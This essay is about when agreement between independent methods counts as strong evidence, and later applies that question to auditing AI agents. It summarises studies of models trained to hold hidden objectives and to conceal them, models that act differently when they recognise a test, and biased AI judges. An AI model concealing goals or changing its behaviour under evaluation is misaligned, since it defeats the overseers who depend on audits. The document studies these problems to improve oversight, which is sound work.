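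The argument about the third view is less convincing. A scientist who is unsure whether the difference matters can give some probability to both the target and a rival that predicts disagreement. Suppose the investigator considers the rooms equally likely. In room B, either everyone saw the murder, or nobody did and they agreed on a random answer, and these two possibilities are also equally likely. The first person names the first suspect.

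| | After one answer | After a second, matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Room B: everyone saw the murder and the first suspect did it | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Room A: the first person was guessing | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The first row is a possible target hypothesis, and the second is a rival that gives a 75 percent chance of disagreement. The matching answer favors the target over the rival, much as we would expect on Schupbach's account, though far from conclusively. Harris's dilemma therefore shows that the account fails only for scientists who are sure whether the models' differences matter, and Harris thinks climate scientists are often unsure.

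Harris credits Ryan O'Loughlin with the more practical objection that real climate models differ in many ways at once. Their agreement therefore doesn't eliminate any one rival explanation as neatly as agreement between models that differ only in their treatment of clouds would.

### One account for models and experiments

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that agreement has the same value whether it comes from models or experiments. To test whether an object falls at about 10 meters per second after one second, we could use a radar gun or a model of falling bodies. Either can be faulty, but if we have reason to trust it, its result makes the hypothesis more probable. Nothing in probability theory requires us to treat the two results differently.

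For two reports R1 and R2, Dethier uses a formula based on the measure of similarity S from earlier:

likelihood ratio of both = [S(R1, R2 | H) / S(R1, R2 | not-H)] × likelihood ratio of R1 × likelihood ratio of R2.

This suggests an answer to worries about incompatible assumptions, because S measures how the models' reports are correlated, not whether their assumptions could all be true. Newton's physics and general relativity, for example, contradict each other but make almost identical and extremely accurate predictions for many phenomena.

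The formula also works for room A. Each person who names the first suspect provides a likelihood ratio of 2, and the similarity factor for two people is 0.92, so their combined ratio is about 3.7. This calculation doesn't require a hypothesis on which both people saw the murder.

Dethier gets this generality by assuming less than Schupbach does, so the formula gives less guidance. Researchers can use it to combine the probabilities, but not to find them or to choose which method to try next. Dethier concedes that for climate models it is virtually impossible to judge how much agreement adds.

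Dethier also accepts that useful agreement is usually harder to obtain from models. As scientists learn more about something, they gain more ways of measuring it. Perrin, for example, could use the motion of particles to find Avogadro's number only because Einstein's theory had connected the two. But the more scientists know, the harder it becomes to build a new model that fits everything they know. On Dethier's view, this explains why the best-known experimental cases are so much stronger than the usual modeling ones, without implying that agreement works differently in experiments and models.

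### How agreement among models can bring in evidence

Lehtinen thinks models and experiments do need different accounts. An experimental result is evidence about the world, but a modeler who derives the same result from a second model learns only what the models' assumptions imply.

Lehtinen proposes two rules for this kind of learning. If modelers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions that includes the core assumptions their models share, they should become more confident that the result depends on that core. If they derive it without some other assumption, they should become less confident that it depends on that assumption. For instance, modelers who thought that a predator-prey result might depend on prey having nowhere to hide can derive it from a model in which prey can hide. They then have more reason to think that the result depends on the core, but they do not yet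 have evidence about real animals.

Suppose a family of climate models reproduces observed temperatures and also predicts future warming. If both results depend on the same core assumptions, including the effect of carbon dioxide, then the observed temperatures indirectly support the prediction. The temperatures don't support the prediction if it depends on a false assumption about clouds that played no part in reproducing them. Deriving both results from several models makes it more likely that the results depend on the same core.

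Suppose the observations would raise the probability of the predicted warming to 0.9 if both results depended on the same core, and would otherwise leave it at 0.5. If scientists are 40 percent confident that both depend on the same core, the probability of the predicted warming is 0.66. If further models raise that confidence to 80 percent, the probability rises to 0.82 without any new observations.

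This account does not require future warming to explain what the models do, so it avoids Harris's objection about the target hypothesis. But if modelers later reproduced the observed temperatures without the core, those temperatures would no longer be a reason to trust predictions that depended on the core. Lehtinen also warns that the indirect support may never be very strong, particularly when all the models still share false assumptions.

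Another difference, according to Lehtinen, is that repeating an experiment can be informative but repeating a derivation is not. Dethier replies that people vary their methods to guard against systematic error, which repeating an experiment does not do. Their accounts are easier to reconcile than this disagreement suggests. Dethier's formula describes how to combine reports once their probabilities are known, and Lehtinen's rules describe how learning what follows from a model can change those probabilities.

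## Whether independence can be known or measured

Dethier's formula needs probabilities that researchers may not have, and Stegenga and Menon admit that their own condition (CPI) has a similar problem. To apply it, experimenters would have to know that the causal graph of their case looks like the ideal one, and not like the graphs for a bottleneck, a gang with a dress code of hair and blood, a pair of interacting drugs or a rival hypothesis. They doubt that experimenters can typically know this.

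### Which assumptions are doubtful?

Stegenga (2012) had earlier raised a similar doubt in *Rerum Concordia Discors*, while asking what makes two methods different. Culp's answer is that the methods must rely on different theories. Stegenga finds this too coarse, because epidemiologists treat several study designs as different kinds of evidence even though no separate theory underlies each one.

Counting background assumptions doesn't measure independence either. A scientist who repeats an animal experiment in different socks has to assume that the socks make no difference, but this extra assumption doesn't make the repeat a new method. Two methods that bear on the same hypothesis probably always share some assumptions, so requiring them to share none would be too strict.

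Stegenga's best candidate for a definition of independence is that two methods need to differ only in their *doubtful* assumptions. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Its results may apply well to ordinary patients, but a biased choice of subjects can distort them. A randomized trial largely avoids that bias, but its subjects may be unlike ordinary patients. If both find that a drug works, it is unlikely that these two different problems led to the same wrong result.

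But then someone has to identify the doubtful assumptions. We worry about whether a witness is honest and competent, but rarely about whether the person operating an electron microscope is. A general rule would have to explain why the same component, a person, is suspect in one method and not the other, and Stegenga calls this "a burden unlikely to be met".

Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that scientists don't need a general rule, because they can look for shared errors case by case. Support also comes in degrees, so ruling out one shared error adds some support even if others remain. Stegenga concedes part of this, since he thinks scientists can judge assumptions only case by case and that varied evidence matters even without a sharp definition of it. The remaining question is whether local experiments can uncover shared errors.

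### Checking methods against a known truth

Kuorikoski and Marchionni's main example is fMRI. Brain researchers long distrusted it because nobody fully understood the physics linking the signal to neural activity. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, an experiment convinced these researchers where theory had not. Scientists stimulated a macaque's brain directly with electricity, and the images changed reliably in response. The general approach is to alter the target, or a more accessible stand-in for it, and see whether the methods' results change accordingly.

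Calibrating one method against another is riskier than calibrating it against an established phenomenon. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, takes up William Bechtel's point that scientists often adjust a new technique until it matches an old one, after which the two are no longer independent. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high and we adjust a second one to match it, both will read two degrees too high, and their agreement won't reveal the error. We could find the error by testing either thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature we already know.

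Even calibration against the truth is not enough to establish independence if scientists calibrate each method separately, because that measures only each method's own error rates. In the earlier comparison of definitions, the methods in pairs A and D had identical error rates, but two positive results had a likelihood ratio of 16 for pair A and 7.5 for pair D. To tell such pairs apart, researchers have to apply both methods to the same known cases and count how often both are wrong.

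That can take a lot of cases. When H is false, pair A gives two false positives 4 percent of the time and pair D 8 percent. In 100 cases where H is known to be false, we would expect four double false positives from A and eight from D, and chance could easily hide the difference. In 1,000 such cases we would expect 40 and 80, a difference that chance is unlikely to hide.

Independence is harder to check when the methods are more accurate. If two independent methods each give a false positive 1 percent of the time, both will do so in about one case in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if an error never occurs in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Confirming that joint false positives are no more common than one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 cases where the correct answer is known, with no joint false positive among them. Even a small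 chance of a shared error also weakens the combined evidence most when the methods are this accurate.

### When nobody knows the truth

Medical researchers often have several tests for a disease and no perfect test to compare them with. They can still estimate each test's error rates by using a *latent-class model*. They assume that the people tested fall into two hidden groups, the sick and the healthy, and look for the group sizes and error rates that best reproduce the observed pattern of results.

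Three yes/no tests can give eight patterns of results. Their frequencies must add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. If the tests' errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy, the model also has seven unknowns: how common the disease is, and each test's chance of a positive result in each of the two groups.

| Number of tests | Free frequencies | Unknowns if errors are independent | Left over for checking |
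|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Two tests in one population give too few frequencies to estimate the unknowns. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter solved this by using two populations in which the disease is not equally common. This gives six free frequencies and, if the tests have the same error rates in both populations, six unknowns. But as with three tests in one population, no frequencies are left over to check whether the errors are independent.

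Assuming independence wrongly can do real harm. Suppose that half of the people tested have the disease and that three tests are each right 80 percent of the time, whether or not a person is sick. The third test is independent of the others, but the second sometimes copies the first. A model that assumes independence then gives these estimates:

| The second test | Estimated accuracy of tests 1 and 2 | Estimated accuracy of test 3 |
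|---|---|---|
| Never copies | 80% | 80% |
| Copies half the time | 91% | 72% |
| Always copies | 100% | 68% |

In every row the model fits all seven frequencies perfectly, but it overestimates the accuracy of the two tests linked by copying and underestimates that of the independent test. When the second test copies half the time, the true likelihood ratio for three positives is 24, but the model's estimate is 276.

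With a fourth test, the researchers can detect this error. If all four tests were independent within each group, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times that between tests 3 and 4 would equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times that between tests 2 and 4. If the fourth test, like the third, shares no errors with the others, the first product is 0.68 × 0.36 = 0.24 and the second is 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13. Because the products differ, the researchers can tell that some of the tests share errors.

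They still can't tell which ones. Two quite different explanations predict exactly the same 15 frequencies:

| Which tests share errors | Accuracy of tests 1 and 2 | Accuracy of tests 3 and 4 | Likelihood ratio of four positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 80% | 80% | 96 |
| 3 and 4 | 91% | 72% | 496 |

The data from four tests are not enough to estimate every pairwise dependence. Four tests form six pairs, and each pair could be dependent among the sick, among the healthy or both. This adds 12 unknowns to the original nine, and 15 frequencies are too few to determine all 21. Dendukuri and Joseph, two other statisticians, therefore supplement the data with prior probabilities for the unknowns, so the answer depends partly on what the researchers already believed about the tests.

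A model can also pass the check when its groups differ in something other than what the researchers want to measure. In the earlier example of fear and brain scans, the results are independent once we know whether a certain brain area is active. A latent-class model that divides people by whether that area is active will therefore fit perfectly, however many scans the researchers add. If they label the group with the active area "frightened", and half of all the people really are frightened, three positive scans will seem to make fear 99.9 percent probable, when the true probability is 73 percent.

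Counting how often methods agree is even harder to interpret. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares four verdicts on the same runs of AI agents. The oracle, which decides whether a run has passed, and an automated monitor agreed in flagging 161 runs, when about 93 would be expected if their verdicts were unrelated. The oracle and a rule checker agreed in flagging 178, close to the 171 expected.

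The monitor and the oracle overlap so much because the researchers trained the monitor on the oracle's verdicts. We could not infer this from the counts alone, since two accurate and independent methods would also agree more often than chance. The rule checker's near-chance overlap does not show that it is an independent check on the same failures, because it may be detecting different ones.

### Models with a planted goal

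AI researchers can create the condition they want to detect, which is rarely possible in medicine. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and have trouble controlling for other causes. So they deliberately train a model to have a particular goal or bad habit, and call it a *model organism*, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

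In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the automated scorer that guides training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the language model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth did not, and it was the only team limited to prompting the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

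The three successes are less independent than they may seem, because the teams all examined one model and could draw on the same training data. More importantly, results from one model can't show whether the methods tend to fail in the same cases. And the teams can't play the game again once they have learned the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which was more effective.

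The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running the investigator 16 times on every model with each set. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
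| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

A second AI model writes the varied prompts for the three best tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

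### Do the methods fail on the same models?

Nobody appears to have published a direct measure of independence between methods for testing AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues report each tool's success rate on each model, which is most of what such a measure would require, but they use the rates to determine which tools work best.

Some of their results suggest that different tools miss different behaviors. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs, and adding the Petri transcripts raised this to 41. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, adding the transcripts lowered the number from 60 to 37. Another planted behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only praise. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that examine a model's internals helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages,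 it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

Other results suggest that the tools tend to fail on the same models. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. If some models are hard for every tool, then one tool's failure makes another's more likely, even if the tools have no fault in common.

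An investigator can miss a behavior even when a tool has found evidence of it. For the models that faked programming solutions, one tool pointed directly to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior. For the models that grew steadily more enthusiastic in conversation, the Petri summaries described this plainly, but the investigator misread it as sycophancy. If researchers only counted joint failures, they might attribute one investigator's poor judgment to the two tools, so they would also have to vary the investigator.

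A larger gap in the evidence is that all of these success rates come from models that have the behavior, so they measure only how often a method misses it. How strongly agreement supports H depends even more on how often two methods *both* report a behavior that isn't there. The benchmark does not penalize false reports, since an investigator who guesses wrong nine times still succeeds if the tenth guess is right. Shared false reports are a real possibility, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

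Researchers could measure this with the same 56 models. For any given behavior, four models have it and the other 52 can serve as known negatives. But even if two methods never wrongly agreed on those 52, their joint false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6 percent by the rule of thumb above. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as about 17, even if the methods never missed a behavior that was present. The 52 models also descend from one base model, so they are not 52 separate cases. Nor are they perfectly clean negatives, because the researchers did not remove the base model's own quirks.

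In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) come closest to measuring a common cause of failure. They audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. Among the models with this racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.34) and showed more signs of it in their internal activity (0.49). Reading a model's reasoning and examining its internals both worked less well on models that training had damaged, although the two methods seem very different.

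These are only correlations, and Wang and colleagues found a different pattern for gender bias, where models that kept more of their chat ability showed *fewer* internal signs of it. Still, the results show that how researchers train a model can affect two dissimilar methods at once.

### How well planted goals stand in for acquired ones

A planted goal serves the same purpose here as the macaque's brain did for imaging. It helps only if the methods respond to it much as they would to a goal a model picked up in ordinary training.

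Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give reasons for doubt in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group of models, they tried to make the quirk appear equally often, so that a model would not be easier to audit just because it showed the quirk more often. Four techniques for examining the models' internals still gave very different results depending on the training method. No method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit across quirks and techniques, although mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, the most realistic method, often made it harder to find.

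Quirks were usually much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. If naturally acquired goals are also harder to find, methods that succeed on most models with planted quirks could fail together on the models that matter, whose goals were not planted.

The four techniques were not fully separate either. Three of them started from the same measured differences between the trained model and the original. Two of those three, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate internal activity into words and are mathematically identical at the model's last layer. Szablewski and colleagues point out that this explains some of the similarity between the two lenses' results. This overlap follows from how the techniques work, so no statistical test was needed to discover it.

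Planting a goal can make a model unrealistically easy to audit because narrow training tends to leave a small, readable trace, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn about their own models. It can also make a model unrealistically hard to audit. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule and had learned to give only one-word answers. Some offered no reasoning when asked to explain a decision. After the models were retrained by a gentler method, one technique for reading their internals improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most.

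Planting can also introduce mistakes. In an early version of AuditBench, about 11 percent of the examples in one kind of training contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The affected models began to invent users' replies and answer them. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this behavior in the investigator's transcripts, traced it to the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Kuorikoski and Marchionni recommend this kind of case-by-case checking, and it succeeded here without a general rule for spotting doubtful assumptions.

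Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of planted models, since nobody knows which kind most resembles future systems. The same advice applies to measuring independence. If two methods fail together on many kinds of planted models, that is a good reason to discount their agreement elsewhere. Separate failures are weaker evidence that the methods are independent, because the methods may still share a weakness that appears only when a goal has developed in some other way.

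## What behavioral tests of one trained agent have in common

When nobody has planted an agent's goal, researchers can't count how often two tests fail together. They can still identify possible causes of joint failure and look for evidence about each.

Suppose that a company has trained an AI agent to write software, and that reviewers rated its work during training. H is the hypothesis that the agent now seeks its reviewers' approval, even at the expense of the task. Researchers investigate H with three tests:

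- In a forced-choice scenario, a reviewer has praised some code that contains a flaw. The agent must choose between pointing out the flaw and keeping quiet.
- In an interview, researchers ask the agent what it prefers when a reviewer's opinion conflicts with the needs of the task.
- In a coding task that takes several hours, a reviewer keeps suggesting changes that would make the program worse. The agent can object or go along.

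The three tests form a test battery, a set of behavioral tests that researchers give to one agent to support one claim about its goal. The researchers run every test through the same interface, which includes the software that connects them to the agent, the tools it can use and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before any conversation). The same AI model judges every test. It reads the agent's answers, or the record of its work, and marks the result positive if the agent puts approval ahead of the task and negative if it doesn't.

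The three tests share the agent's training, the interface and the judge. Three positive results would still look impressive because the tests seem different. One takes seconds and another takes hours, and the agent only describes its preferences in the interview but has to act on them in the coding task.

### Where the shared factors enter

Each test involves the same causal chain:

training data that shaped the goal → H → behavior → score

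H influences the agent's behavior in all three tests, so it is a common cause of the three scores, as it should be. Three other shared factors enter the chain after H:

| Shared factor | What it affects | How it could cause false positives on all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training text about such tests | Behavior | The agent imitates AI agents it has read about |
| Interface | Behavior | The system prompt tells the agent to be agreeable |
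| Evaluator | Score | The judge mistakes politeness for approval-seeking |

It is no objection to the battery that a single training process produced the goal all three tests are meant to detect. If reviewers gave higher ratings to work that flattered them, the agent is more likely to have become an approval-seeker, and all three tests are more likely to come back positive. But H screens off those ratings from the results.

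This assumes that H describes the goal in enough detail. Approval-seeking comes in degrees, and a strong approval-seeker is more likely than a weak one to test positive every time. If H is only that the agent seeks approval to some extent, the results will still be correlated when H is true. The same problem arose with the surveyors' hill, where two measurements remained correlated until we knew the exact height.

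The other three factors open paths between the results that H does not block. Each is a potential bottleneck, like the purified extract in the 1944 work on DNA. The researchers know which interface and which judge they used, but they don't know what effect these have, so one result can still be evidence about another. For instance, a positive result on the first test makes it more likely that the system prompt encourages deference, and therefore that the second test will be positive too.

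### Did the agent learn a goal or an answer?

The same text can affect an agent in both ways. An essay about AI systems that flatter their users might make an agent flatter its own users, or it might only teach the agent what people expect an AI to say.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate these effects. They trained language models from scratch on web text, varying only the material about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted. One question asked whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

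Tice and colleagues had written thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation for each of 2,671 of these questions, and added some of them to the training text of two models. They wrote none for the other 1,503. If the models learned only answers from the documents, only their answers to the matched questions should change.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, other questions |
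|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of misaligned AI had a small effect, and only on the matched questions, as we would expect if the model had learned answers rather than a general tendency. The stories of well-behaved AI had a large effect on both sets of questions. They could have changed something like a goal, but all the questions had the same format, so the model may instead have learned a broader rule for answering questions of this kind. To find out, researchers would have to observe what the model does when given a task.

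The harmful effect may not last either. After further training in following instructions and avoiding harm, the model trained on text about misaligned AI gave *fewer* misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary web text.

Training text can also teach a model to do something only when it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wrote 164,470 documents about a fictional family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B began to do this itself. The researchers then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep using the symbol.

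The finished model added the symbol to 91 percent of its answers on a standard multiple-choice exam and to 8 percent of its replies to ordinary chat messages. On two sets of tasks for agents, the figures were 1 percent and zero. Even when Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it belonged to the fictional family and was under evaluation, these figures rose to only 6 percent and 0.4 percent. The low rates may therefore mean that the habit did not carry over to longer work, rather than that the model failed to recognize the tasks as tests. In either case, text that distorts an agent's answers to short questions may not affect its behavior in a long coding task, and the coding task would then lack a fault that the other two tests share.

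The interview seems especially vulnerable to what an agent has read about AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, which is close to what H is about. Predicted and actual behavior correlated at only 0.04 on average. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were given the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

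The models' answers therefore reflected general ideas about AI assistants, presumably learned from training text, more than any special knowledge of themselves. Asking about the model itself did consistently make the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behavior by 15 percentage points. So an agent's denial that it seeks approval is weak evidence against H. An admission may also be weak evidence for H, if the agent is only repeating a common description of AI assistants.

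An agent may also have seen the test itself during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a model that often wrote during tests that it remembered similar tasks. It also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. The speaker thought this probably came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. A judge might count such a search in the coding task as approval-seeking. Whether it should depends on whether the search reflects a goal or a habit the agent picked up from similar earlier tasks.

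### How the interface changes the answers

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, each with two options labeled A and B. Models sometimes favor a letter regardless of what it stands for, so researchers usually swap the labels in half of the trials. This can hide the preference for a letter. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose B in all 20 trials with one labeling and all 20 with the labels swapped. It therefore chose each option half the time, as a model with no preference between them would.

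How often this happened depended on how Won and colleagues accessed the model. In the next table, decisiveness is 0 if a model splits its choices evenly between the options and 1 if it always chooses the same option. The "same letter" columns show the share of dilemmas in which the model mostly gave the same letter regardless of which option that letter labeled.

| Connection | Opus 4.8: decisiveness | Opus 4.8: same letter | Sonnet 5: decisiveness | Sonnet 5: same letter |
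|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's command-line program | 0.34 | 61% | 0.48 | 50% |
| Direct connection | 0.66 | 39% | 0.79 | 28% |
| With reasoning turned on | 0.64 | 22% | 0.67 | 17% |

A model with no preference would appear to favor a letter in about 34 percent of dilemmas by chance, so the 61 percent for Opus is clearly a fault, but the 50 percent for Sonnet may not be. A DeepSeek model changed more. Its decisiveness was 0.06 through one program, where it gave the same letter on every dilemma, and 0.63 through a direct connection with reasoning turned on.

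If the software agent favored a letter in this way, the forced-choice scenario would give the same result whether or not H was true. But this fault would not affect the interview or the coding task, which have no lettered options. The tests in the battery all share only some features of an interface. One is the system prompt, and Won and colleagues found that an agent-style system prompt alone changed a model's pattern of choices.

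Models' answers to questions about values are more sensitive to format than their answers to questions of fact. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, varied the format of both kinds of question for four model families and measured how often a model gave its most common answer.

| What changed | Questions of fact | Questions about values or opinions |
|---|---|---|
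| Order of the options | 49% | 33% |
| Layout of the prompt | 87% | 74% |
| Labels of the options | 83% | 77% |
| Rephrased instructions | 94% | 89% |
| Individual words replaced by near-synonyms | 94% | 93% |

Wording mattered much less than the order of the options. Researchers disagree about whether the forced-choice format matters. *GYROval* (2026) cites studies in which forcing a choice made models' preferences look weaker or stronger, and one in which answers were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

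Several of these effects are easy to reduce. *Mind the Gap* averaged over five wordings of each question and let models answer that it depends. Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model gives the same letter after the labels are swapped. They also found that when two models clearly favored opposite options, the disagreement was usually genuine, because a model that always gives the same letter ends up midway between the options.

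Researchers could also run the battery through a second interface with a different system prompt. If the agent put approval first through only one interface, they would know that the first three results had depended partly on the interface, but not which interface showed the agent's real goal. Won and colleagues likewise do not treat the setting with reasoning turned on as showing a model's true values.

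### When the agent recognizes a test

The interface can also affect an agent by making it obvious that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed language models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Their score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the best models scored about 0.83 and humans about 0.92.

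Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated the experiment with 37 smaller open models, using only chat conversations. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance, but the best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for humans on the same material.

Part of this ability may just be noticing what tests look like. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose. Some ordinary requests looked like exam questions, and some test items looked like casual conversation. The best score fell to 0.62, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

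Devbunova found the same problem in a method that looks in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. A classifier trained in the usual way labeled 94.5 percent of ordinary requests as tests after Devbunova rewrote them as exam questions. A classifier trained on examples that separated format from purpose made this mistake 7.2 percent of the time.

Researchers also can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of each of the six models they examined. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs on an honesty test gave no hint that the model had noticed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5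 when asked afterwards (45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5) but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3 percent, down from 11.0). Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often.

Recognizing a test matters to the battery only if it changes behavior, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which suggests it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

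Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models that researchers had trained to write code slightly differently when tested. Removing every mention of testing from the models' reasoning still left a difference of 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one.

Other results point to smaller or less specific effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0 percent. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the request came with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 percent when it came with a statement that the situation was real. The models may therefore have been reacting to any hint that the answer mattered.

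*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap of more than 1 percent in only 5 of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that a model's statements about being tested had limited influence on what it did.

Recognizing the tests could distort the battery's results in either direction. An agent that seeks approval might hide that goal from testers who would disapprove, and all three tests would then miss it. An agent without that goal might take the scenario for a test of obedience and defer to the reviewer every time, producing three false positives. The agent's belief about the test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning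 described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. The software agent might well see the coding task as a test of its abilities and the interview as a test of its limits. Recognition would then make their results differ, so agreement between them would be harder to attribute to recognition.

Many of the cues that reveal a test come from the interface, so researchers can try to remove them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned being tested when placed in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaving. Deleting instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated test awareness even in capable models.

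If the agent recognizes every test whatever researchers do, the results may still be evidence of how it behaves when tested. But the researchers want to know whether it seeks approval in ordinary use, and they can't learn that from agreement among three tests it recognizes. Economists have the same difficulty when they try to draw conclusions about everyday generosity from laboratory games.

### One judge for three scores

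The judge affects how the agent's actions are scored but not the actions themselves, so researchers who doubt a judge can rescore the saved records without running the agent again. Rescoring can't correct for a bad interface.

Rescoring the same responses can make a large difference to a test's result. Nayan and colleagues tested 140 combinations of a model and a way of framing harmful requests, to see whether the framing changed how often the model complied. They scored the same responses twice, once with a simple keyword rule and once with an AI judge. The AI judge's scores showed a statistically significant change in 21 combinations, and the keyword rule's scores showed one in only 1.

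The most studied bias is a judge's preference for its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on a set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias slightly, so hiding that information would have done little to correct it.

Much of the apparent bias may arise because a judge that answered a question wrongly is also likely to have trouble judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often judges chose their own wrong answer with how often they chose another model's equally wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

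Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, favored its own inferior answers 37.6 percent of the time on one set of questions, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it favored another model's inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 22.9 points, so a model's bias toward its own answers is sometimes real.

Newer judges also vary in whether they favor their own answers. Before any adjustment, three of the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) scored their own answers significantly higher, and two scored them significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

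Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the study controlled for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41 percent.

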